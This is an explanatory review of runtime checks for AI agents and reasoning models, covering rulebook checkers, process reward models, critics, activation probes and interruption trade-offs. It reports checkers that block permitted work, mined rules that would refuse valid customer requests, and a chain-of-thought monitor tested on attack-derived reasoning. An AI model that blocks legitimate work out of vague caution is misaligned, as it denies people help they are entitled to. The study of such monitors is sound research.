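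Software agents often have to follow rulebooks written for people. To turn a rulebook into checkers, Bhat and colleagues give it to a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.7, along with a description of the task and the list of available tools. The model writes a checker for each rule and specifies which checkers to run on each tool call. It does this once, before the agent starts work, which cost about $2 for a telecom company's rulebook. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Interwhen*, people can review and validate the resulting Python code.

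But reviewing code for a long rulebook is laborious and takes expertise. Bhat and colleagues therefore also built a version in Lean, which can check mathematical proofs as well as run programs. For each rule, the language model writes a formal specification, a checker, and a proof that the checker accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the specification. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work. A person then only has to compare each specification with the sentence it came from.

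The proof rules out coding mistakes. For example, the telecom rulebook lets an agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan. If the specification permits exactly 2 GB but the code accepts only smaller amounts, no valid proof exists, and Lean rejects the checker.

The proof does not show that the specification matches the rulebook. For example, Bhat and colleagues say in one place that a refund must go to the original payment source, and Microsoft describes the rule the same way. Elsewhere they give a fuller version that also allows a gift card. A specification based on the shorter version would block permitted refunds, and its proof would still succeed. A person compared all 20 telecom rules with their specifications and found no mismatches, but another rulebook might be harder to formalise.

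Part of that comparison can be automated. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of whether agents follow rules, formalises the same rules both as a list of checks on the agent's actions and as a model of what each tool requires and changes. One check, for example, requires an agent to look up the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker. z3 searches for a short sequence of actions on which the two versions conflict. A conflict shows that at least one version is wrong and gives a concrete example to inspect. If z3 finds none, both versions may still contain the same misreading of the rulebook.

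*Soteria* (2026) applies formal checks to an agent's whole plan before it runs. It uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to prove that every tool call has valid arguments, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible execution obeys the rules. A checker that examines one call at a time could not prove that the plan won't get stuck, because a sequence of individually allowed calls can still lead to a dead end. The drawback is that the agent has to commit to an explicit plan in advance.

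### Getting the right facts to the checker

A checker that has been proved correct still gives a wrong verdict if it receives wrong values. interwhen's extraction was almost free of errors on mazes and tool calls, but the evidence is weaker for values that a small language model extracted from users' messages. The model made no errors on 398 such values, which is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%.

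Extraction is much harder when a rule depends on the meaning of ordinary prose. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, designed a rule language for experts with little programming experience. A rule has the form "if this, then that", and each term in it comes with a description in plain English. One regulation of Singapore's rail system bans chewing gum on railway premises, which becomes:

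InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A language model reads a text and marks each term as true, false or unknown for every person in it. In one story, Alex chews gum on a train and the gum lands on a stranger. The model marks both terms as true for Alex, so a logic program finds a violation. The model marks chewing gum as unknown for the stranger, so the program draws no conclusion about the stranger.

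A research scientist took three days to encode 31 of the 53 rail regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 models on 304 short scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. They compared each model's own judgement with a combined system that reported a violation if either the model or the encoded rules did. Adding the rules raised the detection rate by 16 to 50 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the most, from 37.0% to 87.2%, but the share of harmless scenarios it correctly cleared fell from 100% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such false alarms mainly to the language model that reads the text. The combined system could not detect fewer violations or raise fewer false alarms than the model alone, so the gain in detection has to be weighed against the added false alarms. The test included only 24 harmless scenarios, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

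In another test, Zhang and colleagues used three rules to check solutions to school-level inequality problems. With DeepSeek-V3 interpreting the text, the system detected 52.2% of one model's wrong solutions. With the smaller Qwen 2.5 32B and the same rules and logic program, it detected 21.7%. interwhen's low error rates therefore probably depend heavily on the regular structure of tool calls and maze moves, and rules about prose would need a separate test of extraction.

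### Telecom agents, layer by layer

*τ²-Bench* tests customer-service agents and includes a set of telecom support tasks. Bhat and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on 114 of these in a "solo" mode, in which the agent controls all the tools and has the customer's information from the start. They added checks in three layers:

| Checks | Success rate | Text generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.17% | 100% |
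| From the rulebook | 42.11% | 117% |
| Plus rules mined from failed runs | 71.10% | 97% |
| Plus checks derived from the user's request | 87.70% | 97% |

The rulebook checks contribute about 10 of the 55.5 points gained, and the other two layers contribute the rest. With interwhen, compliance rose from 62% to 100% on two rules that Bhat and colleagues could check directly in the logs. But an agent can follow the rulebook and still fail the task, for example by stopping before it has fixed the customer's problem.

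The last layer addresses such omissions. A small language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the request seems to require. Before the conversation ends, a program checks that the agent has made them. This layer alone raised success only from 32.17% to 38.67%, but it added nearly 17 points when combined with the other two, probably because completing the list helps only if each action is also correct. Of the three layers, it is the closest to the benchmark's scoring, which compares the agent's actions with an expected sequence. The small model derives its list from the request, not the answer key, but real customers often describe their problem without specifying what they need done.

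With the same other layers, the Lean checkers scored 83.77% and the hand-validated Python checkers scored 87.70%. Bhat and colleagues report no error bars, but with 114 tasks each score could have a standard error of three to five points, so this difference may be due to chance. The gains from the second and third layers are too large to be due to chance.

The full set of checks also helped other models in solo mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 47.1% to 84.3% and GPT-5.4 mini from 71.5% to 94.7%. In a harder "dual" mode, a simulated customer must also take actions, such as changing a phone setting, and the agent must guide them through conversation. The full set raised Qwen3-30B from 24.56% to 55.26% in this mode. The rulebook checks alone raised it to 41.20%, more than half of the total gain, so they look considerably more valuable in dual mode than in solo mode.

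### How far the mined rules fit the benchmark

Bhat and colleagues found the mined rules by running the unaided model on ten training tasks and searching the logs for requirements missing from the rulebook. They added these requirements to the rulebook and regenerated the checkers without editing the code by hand. They report that none of the ten tasks was used for evaluation.

They quote only one mined rule, which concerns the data allowance. The rulebook lets the agent add at most 2 GB, but the benchmark counts a task as solved only if the agent adds exactly 2 GB. The mined rule encodes what the benchmark rewards, so an agent that followed it with real customers might refuse a legitimate request for less than 2 GB.

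Keeping the ten training tasks separate from the test tasks gives less protection than usual because *τ²-Bench* generates its tasks from a small set of reusable building blocks. Ten tasks may therefore reveal requirements that recur throughout the test. The 29 points from the mined rules are best read as the gain available after studying how this benchmark marks its tasks, and a new rulebook would not yield that gain at first.

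There is still a case for mining rules, because real organisations also have requirements that nobody has written down, and examining failures is a sensible way to find them. Ten runs is little effort for such a large improvement. But in a company, someone would have to decide whether a pattern in the failures reflects a real requirement or a quirk of how the company measures success. A better test of the method would mine rules from some kinds of task and evaluate them on tasks made from different building blocks. The retail results don't settle the question, because success rose from 34.21% to 44.74% with the rulebook and mined rules together, and Bhat and colleagues give no separate figure for the rulebook.

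### Vague rules and blocked work

Safety rules are often much less exact than a data limit. AgentSafetyBench, a test of whether agents avoid harmful actions, doesn't provide specific rules, only general types of failure, such as calling tools before obtaining the necessary information. A program can't apply these descriptions directly, so Bhat and colleagues had a language model turn them into lists of tools to block, tools to call in a certain order and results to double-check. In one version, the lists depend only on the available tools. For instance, the model blocks a tool if its description labels it unreliable or experimental. A second version adds rules written for each user request.

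| Checks | Safety score | Helpfulness on tasks the agent can complete safely | Text generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.75% | 98.24% | 100% |
| General rules | 58.34% | 95.38% | 107% |
| General rules plus rules for each request | 72.31% | 89.26% | 132% |

Safety improved by almost 24 points, but helpfulness on harmless tasks fell by 9. Bhat and colleagues attribute the loss to vague rules, which make the checkers overly cautious. Their instructions to the language model probably also contributed. For the request-specific rules, they told it that its "PRIMARY job" was to identify tools to block, although they also warned it not to obstruct genuine requests. The checking code in this version is still deterministic, but it enforces a language model's judgement about which actions are dangerous, so its verdicts can be wrong when that judgement is wrong.

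## Checking steps with models and internal signals

A chain of thought contains many claims that no program can test, such as "it is enough to consider even numbers" or "the second condition doesn't matter here". To check these, a runtime verifier needs a component that has learned to recognise bad reasoning. Researchers have tried three kinds. A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a score. A critic is a language model that reads the reasoning and describes any errors. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the reasoning model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. All three can check far more of the reasoning than an algebra system can, but their results are estimates.

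### Scores from a process reward model

Developers usually make a PRM by training a language model on labelled steps to output a number for each step instead of text. Human annotators can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, or another language model can judge each step. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how many attempts reach the known answer. Those labels are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a sound one. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that labels estimated this way generalise worse than labels from people or from a model acting as judge.

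Producing good labels takes a lot of compute. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the training set for the Qwen-Math family of PRMs at 860,000 examples, and cites an estimate that labelling steps on a similar scale with a language model takes 17 billion tokens.

At run time, a PRM reads the problem and the solution so far and returns a score for the latest step. This is quick because the PRM doesn't generate any text. The verifier flags the step if the score falls below a threshold that the designer chooses. The system can then resample the step or insert "wait", but it needs another model to write a specific corrective message because the score doesn't explain the error.

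PRMs also become outdated. They learn from solutions written by the models available when their training data was collected, and newer models write differently and make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that general-purpose Qwen3 models, given only a prompt to act as critics, outperform a specialised PRM with 72 billion parameters. Most PRMs also misjudge self-corrections, as described earlier.

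### Streaming-VR

*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) describes Streaming-VR, an early system for checking prose during generation. It checks factual answers rather than chains of thought. A small verifier, Mistral 7B, judges each new sentence true or false, and a larger model, GPT-4o, rewrites and replaces any sentence judged false.

To train the verifier, Ko and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase sentences from reference answers to make true examples and add wrong information to make false ones. A false sentence always came last, after a run of true ones. The verifier therefore learned to judge the newest sentence assuming the earlier ones were true, much like the step verifier that Balcan and colleagues define.

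Streaming-VR raised Llama-3.1 8B's factual score from 23.7 to 29.4 on ambiguous questions answered without reference passages. A comparison method that rewrote the entire answer whenever it contained a false sentence also reached 29.4, but GPT-4o wrote 117 tokens per answer with that method, compared with 64 with Streaming-VR. When GPT-4o also wrote the original answers, Streaming-VR lowered their score from 34.8 to 29.4.

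Ko and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o over-corrected answers that were already good. The amount of rewriting suggests that the verifier was partly responsible. GPT-4o wrote about 62 replacement tokens per answer when correcting its own answers, almost as many as when correcting Llama's, even though its own were more accurate and equally long. A verifier that could tell true sentences from false ones should have flagged less text in the more accurate answers.

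All three models' answers also ended up with nearly the same score, between 29.4 and 29.6, so the result depended mostly on the model that did the rewriting. When Mistral 7B did the rewriting, Llama's score didn't improve.

Ko and colleagues simulated streaming by cutting finished answers into sentences and passing them to the verifier one at a time, so correcting a sentence could not change the sentences after it. The experiment shows that rewriting single sentences takes less text than rewriting whole answers, but not that an early correction prevents later errors.

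### A monitor that reads every paragraph

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks chains of thought and needs no training. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a long prompt, and it runs in parallel with the reasoning model. Each time the reasoning model completes a paragraph, the monitor receives the problem and all the reasoning so far. It reports whether the latest paragraph contains an error and, if so, which of nine types it is. It also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, quotes the faulty words and explains what is wrong with them.

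The prompt limits false alarms by requiring the monitor to judge only the latest paragraph and not to flag guesses or questions such as "Maybe X is true". When the monitor flags a paragraph, the system stops the reasoning model without trying to repair the reasoning, although the quote and explanation would be useful in a corrective message.

Wang and colleagues tested several monitors on 450 chains of thought that contained errors. Some were ordinary solutions to mathematics problems, and others came from attacks designed to mislead a model or make it ramble. A monitor succeeded only if it identified the exact paragraph containing the first error. The table compares a PRM with Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the four language models tested, with and without the list of error types in its prompt.

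| Error type | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Gemini-3-Flash, no list | Gemini-3-Flash, with list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinterpreting the question | 68% | 92% | 94% |
| Leaving out a condition | 22% | 40% | 42% |
| Translating words into the wrong symbols | 52% | 78% | 76% |
| Logical fallacy | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Calculation error | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Contradicting an earlier step | 94% | 94% | 96% |
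| Going round in a loop | 88% | 2% | 94% |
| Drifting from the goal | 88% | 30% | 98% |
| Concluding too early | 48% | 44% | 92% |
| All types, weighted equally | 68% | 63% | 87% |

The list added 24 points for Gemini-3-Flash, but almost all of that came from the last three error types. Without the list, the model apparently didn't count repetition or drift as errors. These three types are rare in ordinary reasoning. They made up at most 1.7% of errors in solutions to Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, while logical fallacies and calculation errors made up about 60%. Weighting the table by the Omni-MATH error frequencies gives roughly 88% with the list and 85% without it, compared with 68% for the PRM. The list therefore helps most against attacks and runaway loops, and a simple prompt without it does nearly as well on everyday mistakes.

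Omitted conditions were the hardest errors to find, probably because an omission leaves nothing in the text that looks wrong. The monitor has to compare the reasoning with the problem to see what is missing. Still, the critic found 42% of omissions and 94% of misinterpretations, and the algebra checker cannot find either kind of error.

On 193 correct solutions, Gemini-3-Flash raised a false alarm on two and the PRM on seven. These were conventional worked solutions, though, and a long chain of thought gives a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. If, for illustration, each correct solution had eight paragraphs, a false-alarm rate of 1% per solution would be about 0.13% per paragraph, and a correct chain of 200 paragraphs would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

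The monitor also depends on paragraph breaks to separate steps. In one case, a small reasoning model got stuck in a loop without starting a new paragraph. The monitor received the whole loop as a single step, detected it, and then started quoting all of it until it reached its output limit. The run took 50 seconds instead of 42. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting the text after a fixed number of tokens when no break appears.

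### Scoring against critiquing

A critic takes time to write its verdict. It would be faster to run a language model over the reasoning without generating any text and check where its predictions change. Language models assign a probability to each possible next token, so we might expect a model given the correct solution to assign a low probability to a wrong step.

Maniparambil and colleagues tested this with models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. Each model first produced wrong solutions of its own. It then read them again, this time with the reference solution in its prompt. For each token yₜ, Maniparambil and colleagues measured how much the reference changed the token's probability:

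Δₜ = log P(yₜ | problem, reference, text so far) − log P(yₜ | problem, text so far)

A useful signal would be negative just after an error, meaning that the reference solution had made the wrong continuation less likely. The researchers also measured how far the model's whole set of predictions shifted at each token. If this shift is a useful signal, it should be largest near the error. To remove the effect of having any solution in the prompt, they subtracted the same measurements made with the solution to a different problem.

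The reference made very little difference. With Qwen3-1.7B, the shift in predictions after the first error differed from the shift after sound sentences by only −0.17 standard deviations on the puzzles and by 0.14 and 0.07 on the mathematics sets. The largest model's predictions moved away from its errors on the puzzles, but hardly at all on mathematics. Averaged over whole solutions, the signal from the Qwen models could not reliably separate correct from wrong solutions to the same problem.

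Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is a search that requires comparing two solutions, which may take different routes. In their view, a model that only predicts the next token never makes that comparison, so they asked models to write a critique using the same reference. The critic had to quote a few words from each place where the reasoning went wrong and explain the error. A critique succeeded if at least one quotation fell within five sentences of a confirmed error. All the critics in the table worked on solutions by Qwen3-1.7B.

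| Critic | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics | Quotations copied exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 62% | 67% | 95–98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 22% | 27% | 82–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, on its own solutions | 20% | 18% | 21% | 64–77% |

Writing clearly helped the strongest critic. The smaller ones did poorly even though they had the correct solution, the prompt told them that the answer was wrong, and they could name up to five places where the error might be. Some of their successes were probably luck, since each guess had a margin of five sentences on either side.

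In one example, the task was to find the residue of sin(1/z), which is 1, the coefficient of 1/z in the series 1/z − 1/(6z³) + …. Qwen3-1.7B answered 0, reasoning that the function has no pole at zero, only an "essential singularity". GPT-5.2 quoted the three sentences where this argument fails. When Qwen3-1.7B critiqued its own solution, it quoted its final answer and a line from its instructions. Its explanation gave the correct residue, which it could have taken from the reference, but did not identify the mistake, so a runtime verifier could not have used the critique to choose a rollback point.

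When Maniparambil and colleagues replaced the reference in the prompt with GPT-5.2's critique, the shift in Qwen3-1.7B's predictions after an error rose to between 0.75 and 0.99 standard deviations, and words such as "Wait" and "But" became more likely. On the puzzles, such a word was the most likely next token at 23.9% of the positions examined after errors, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With only the reference, the figure was 4.9% after both errors and sound sentences.

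Without the explanation, the quotation still made the model react in the right place, but it pushed the model away from the wrong continuation much less, at −0.16 on the puzzles instead of −0.62. A corrective message should therefore probably include the reason as well as the location, as the messages from interwhen and the algebra checker already do.

These results are not evidence against PRMs, because the models that only gave scores had not been trained to score. A PRM is trained on labelled errors, and the one that Wang and colleagues tested located 68% of them. The results also don't show how well critics would work in a runtime verifier, where they would have no reference solution and no advance indication that the answer will be wrong. Every solution in the test contained a mistake, so a critic that always reported one would not have been penalized.

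### Lenient and harsh critics

Zhou and colleagues did measure false alarms, but on finished solutions. They asked general-purpose models to check each solution paragraph by paragraph and report the first error, if any. The models made two kinds of mistake, which Zhou and colleagues describe as being not strict enough or too strict.

In a lenient verdict, Qwen3-8B accepted a solution that had simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The critic had repeated the solution's arithmetic rather than redoing it. In a harsh verdict, the same model rejected a correct calculation of the area of a rectangle 4 yards by 5 yards because it objected to how the solution had identified the length and width, which doesn't affect the area. Zhou and colleagues found that in harsh verdicts, critics often treat flaws of style or wording as errors in reasoning. A runtime verifier that did this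 would constantly interrupt sound work, because a chain of thought is a rough draft and has many such flaws.

In both examples, the critic seems to have settled on a verdict first and then written a justification. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the verdict in the critic's activations at the paragraph break just before it discusses a step. They had the critic review each of several hundred faulty solutions 16 times, and kept those that it sometimes wrongly accepted and sometimes correctly rejected. Subtracting the average activations before wrong acceptances from the average before correct rejections gave a "strictness" direction d. During later reviews, they added this direction to the activations h at every paragraph break:

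h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here α sets the strength of the push, and the rest of the formula keeps the overall size of the activations unchanged. At the most effective setting, the push reduced wrong acceptances by 33.3% on one set of mathematics solutions. A similar push towards leniency reduced wrong rejections by 56.5%. The critic's explanations changed along with its verdicts. In the first example, the critic now calculated x + 59 and identified the arithmetic error.

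Making the critic stricter also made it reject more correct solutions, and making it more lenient had the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues' full method, VerifySteer, is designed to avoid this trade-off. A small classifier first estimates whether the solution is correct, and the system then makes the critic stricter or more lenient accordingly. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results in reasoning mode on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent olympiad and university competition problems.

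| Method | Wrong solutions with the first error located | Correct solutions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% |
| Stricter prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% |
| Stricter prompt, majority vote of eight reviews | 18.8% | 92.1% |
| Stricter prompt with VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% |

VerifySteer has the highest harmonic mean of the two columns, the measure Zhou and colleagues use to rank the four methods. For a runtime verifier, the majority vote may be the better choice if the computation it requires is acceptable. It locates slightly fewer errors, but it wrongly rejects only 8% of correct solutions, against 24% for VerifySteer. On a critic already trained for this kind of review, VerifySteer raised the two columns from 28.5% to 37.3% and from 76.2% to 81.0%. But its classifier reads the complete solution before choosing a direction, and at run time it would have to choose after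 reading only part of the solution.

All the methods miss most of the errors on these problems. Qwen3-8B located 12.8% of them with a basic prompt, while Gemini-3-Flash located 87% of the errors in the test by Wang and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the critics, but the solutions here are also much harder to judge. Wang and colleagues drew many of their chains from grade-school problems, and a critic that can barely solve a problem will struggle to check an attempt at it. A critic's accuracy on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the problems where a reasoning model most needs checking.

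### Probes on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the reasoning model's activations as input, rather than its text. To train one, researchers run the model over text with labelled steps, record its activations, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from them. The model already computes these activations at run time, so the probe adds almost no computation. Only the developers of a closed model can use a probe on it, because no one else has access to its activations.

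In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to track reasoning as a model generates it. They treat each sentence as a step and use "hallucination" for any step that introduces incorrect or unsupported information. Claude 4.5 gave two labels to each of about 200,000 sentences from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one for whether the sentence itself introduced an error and one for whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong overall. The two labels can differ because a sound sentence can continue reasoning that has already gone wrong.

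The first probe reads only the current sentence. It takes a weighted average of the activations of the sentence's tokens. The weights rise smoothly from the first token to the last, which counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, because later tokens carry more of the sentence's meaning. Averaging over all the reasoning so far worked less well, because each new sentence changed the average less and less.

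The second probe uses the same activations and the first probe's score to estimate how likely it is that the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong. Training penalises it for keeping this estimate low when the first probe flags a problem, but the estimate can fall again if the model corrects itself.

Lu and colleagues measure the first probe by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong sentence higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%. The second probe's estimate at the last sentence serves as a prediction of whether the final answer is wrong. The last column gives the approximate accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, based on the share of wrong answers in the dataset.

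| Model | AUC for single sentences | Accuracy on final answers | Always predicting the common outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 78.0% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.7% | 76.1% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 93.3% | 87.5% | 52% |

The probe's 78% accuracy on Llama is only a few points better than assuming every answer is wrong. The probe was much more informative on the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained as a reasoning model. That is encouraging for runtime verifiers, but the evidence comes from a single reasoning model.

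The first probe is weakest early in the reasoning, where an interruption would save the most text. On Llama, it caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of the reasoning, but over 80% in the last third. About a quarter of its flags were false alarms throughout. A lower alarm threshold may catch some of the missed early errors, because the probe was better at ranking early sentences than late ones, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.82. Errors are rarer at the start, so the probe gives low scores there, and many errors fall below the fixed threshold of 0.5.

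The second probe's estimate rises quickly after an error and falls slowly. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the model corrected itself, but the estimate stayed high until the model had written several more sound sentences. A verifier that relied on this estimate might interrupt the model again just after it has fixed an error. Lu and colleagues tested only detection, so it is not known how the probes would behave after an interruption.

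### Probes on unfamiliar models

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, looked for a model's first reasoning error by tracking how its activations change from one step to the next. They proposed that activations change fairly regularly during sound reasoning and jump suddenly at the first error. In one analysis, 84% of first errors lay outside the region where most correct steps fell, but only 41% of the steps after an error did. Activations may therefore soon look normal again after an error, so a probe that checks only occasionally could miss the jump.

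They trained two detectors. The first compares each step with the correct steps of the same solution, so it needs to know in advance which steps are correct. Its only purpose is to show how much information the activations might contain. They trained the second to imitate the first using only the activations. It processes the solution in both directions, so it works only after the solution is finished. A runtime version would have to work without the later steps.

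The second detector reached an AUC of about 94% on the model it was trained on. On the other two models, its AUC ranged from 33% to 59%, mostly close to guessing and sometimes worse. It also did poorly on datasets it wasn't trained on. Alvarez and Baheri attribute this to the detector learning how a particular model or dataset encodes things, rather than a general sign of error. Even in familiar conditions, it correctly identified the first error in only 34% of cases on ProcessBench, compared with 46% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token.

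Anyone using a probe would have to retrain it for each new model and probably retest it on each new kind of task. A critic doesn't need this retraining because it reads text, which any model can write.

### Detecting a wrong turn without correcting it

If a model's activations show that its reasoning has gone wrong, a system might be able to correct the reasoning by changing the activations directly. It would add the direction that represents "correct" to them, much as Zhou and colleagues did to make a critic stricter, and would not need to send a corrective message.

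*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a very small model (3 million parameters) trained from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle. The player combines up to six numbers to reach a target, and the model writes out its search, including where it gives up on an attempt and backtracks. The puzzle is useful because a program can determine after every move whether the target is still reachable. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 leaves the solution one move away (500 − 75 = 425).

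Probes predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be correct. They did better than chance early in the search, and their AUC reached about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then derived directions from the probes, from the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect runs, and by searching directly for a direction that made correct answers more likely. They added these directions to the activations, varying the part of the network, the point in the search and the strength.

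None of the directions reliably helped. In one set of tests on 256 puzzles, the second method at best corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the third corrected five and spoiled three. Using the probes' directions across all attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) corrected three answers and spoiled seven. Intervening more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

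Steering with a single direction may have worked in the strictness experiment because it only had to shift a critic's general inclination to accept or reject. Getting a model out of a dead end takes a particular better move that depends on the current numbers, and a single direction for "correct" can't specify that move. The results come from a tiny model and one kind of puzzle, so larger models may behave differently. Nwadike and colleagues also tried only directions that stay the same across puzzles, and they suggest that more complex, nonlinear methods might work where these failed.

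For now, a probe is better suited to flagging possible errors than to correcting them. It takes so little compute that it could run on every sentence and trigger a slower critic when its score rises. The critic could then check whether there really is an error and write the corrective message.

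## Deciding when to interrupt

A designer who uses a PRM, a critic or a probe has to decide how bad a step must look before the system interrupts. Most steps in a chain of thought are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught errors. Suppose a chain of thought has 200 steps, four of them wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. It will catch about three errors and interrupt sound work about ten times, so about three out of four of its flags will be false alarms even though it judges about 95% of steps correctly.

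How much those ten interruptions matter depends on what the model does next. A false alarm adds a few words if the model rechecks a line and carries on, but it may lead to a wrong answer if the model abandons a correct approach.

### When an accurate critic makes an agent worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this kind of damage in software agents. They trained a small critic to predict whether an agent would fail its task while the agent was still working. The critic reached an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning that failure was likely. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

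On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, none of the three agents improved. Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2.3 percentage points, and GLM-4.7's score was unchanged at best. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5% in the least harmful of the four versions tested. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents nearly always fail, where Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

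Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and d the share of its successes that become failures. Then:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

A critic raises an agent's success rate only if the agent's failure rate p exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs the critic fixes and d is the share of successful runs it breaks. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The critic helped slightly because this failure rate was above the break-even point of about 82%. If an agent with the same r and d failed only half its tasks, the critic would lower its success rate by 22 percentage points.

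Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this before deploying any critic. The estimates of r and d will be rough, though, because 50 tasks with an 11% success rate yield only five or six successes per run. They also include random variation, because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. Even without the critic, a second run would fail some tasks that the first run solved and solve some that it failed. This doesn't bias the overall change in success, but d overstates the damage done by the interruptions themselves.

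Scaling the critic from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters didn't improve its predictions, and Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would add only 4 to 8 points. But the warning gave the agent little help because it did not identify what had gone wrong. The algebra checker raised accuracy despite many unnecessary interruptions, probably because each message pointed to a specific equation that the model could recompute.

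### A model with two states

The formula above treats a run as a single unit. Bhat and colleagues base their proof about checkers without false alarms on a simplified model that follows the run step by step. After each step, the reasoning is either sound or faulty, and six probabilities determine what happens next.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| δ | Chance that sound reasoning becomes faulty at the next step, without an interruption |
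| γ | Chance that faulty reasoning becomes sound again at the next step, without an interruption |
| β | Chance that the verifier flags faulty reasoning |
| β′ | Chance that the verifier lets sound reasoning pass, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − β′ |
| φ_fix | Chance that faulty reasoning becomes sound after a flag |
| φ_safe | Chance that sound reasoning stays sound after a false alarm |

With the verifier running, sound reasoning stays sound with probability a, and faulty reasoning becomes sound with probability b:

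a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe

b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ

Each formula averages over two cases, one with a flag and one without. If q is the chance that the reasoning is sound now, the chance after the next step is aq + b(1 − q). Over many steps this chance settles at a value that no longer changes, where q = aq + b(1 − q). Solving for q gives the long-run share of sound states:

q = b / (1 − a + b)

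Without a verifier, a is 1 − δ and b is γ, so the share is γ/(δ + γ). The verifier therefore helps if b/(1 − a) is greater than γ/δ, that is, if it raises the ratio of the chance of recovering to the chance of going wrong.

Suppose that at each step, sound reasoning has a 5% chance of going wrong and faulty reasoning has a 10% chance of recovering unaided. The long-run share of sound states is then 0.10/0.15, or 67%. Suppose a verifier also catches 80% of faulty states, half of which are then repaired. It raises false alarms on 5% of sound states, and 80% of those alarms are harmless. The probability that a sound state stays sound is a = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.9425, and the probability that a faulty state becomes sound is b = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The long-run share of sound states rises to b/(1 − a + b) = 0.42/0.4775, or 88%.

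If the false-alarm rate is instead 40% and half of the false alarms derail the model, *a* drops to 0.77 and the share drops to 0.42/0.65, or 65%. The model would do slightly better without the verifier, even though the verifier catches and repairs as many errors as before. The table also shows the two cases in between.

| False-alarm rate (hypothetical) | False alarms that do no damage | Long-run share of sound states |
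| --- | --- | --- |
| No verifier | – | 67% |
| 5% | 80% | 88% |
| 5% | 50% | 85% |
| 40% | 80% | 79% |
| 40% | 50% | 65% |

If half of the false alarms derail the model, the verifier stops being worthwhile at a false-alarm rate of about 36%. If only 20% derail it, the verifier never does worse than the baseline, even if it flags every sound state. This supports Bhat and colleagues' advice to word messages mildly where false alarms are common, although milder messages may also lead the model to fix fewer real errors.

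The result depends just as much on how often the model recovers by itself. If it recovered unaided 50% of the time instead of 10%, the share without a verifier would be 91%, and the better of the two verifiers above would lower it to 90%, because its messages would repair errors no more often than the model already does and its false alarms would still cause harm. If the model never recovered unaided, it would end up faulty in the long run, and any verifier that repaired some errors would be an improvement.

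Runs approach these long-run figures quickly. With the first set of numbers and no verifier, a run that starts sound has a 73% chance of being sound after 10 steps and a 68% chance after 20.

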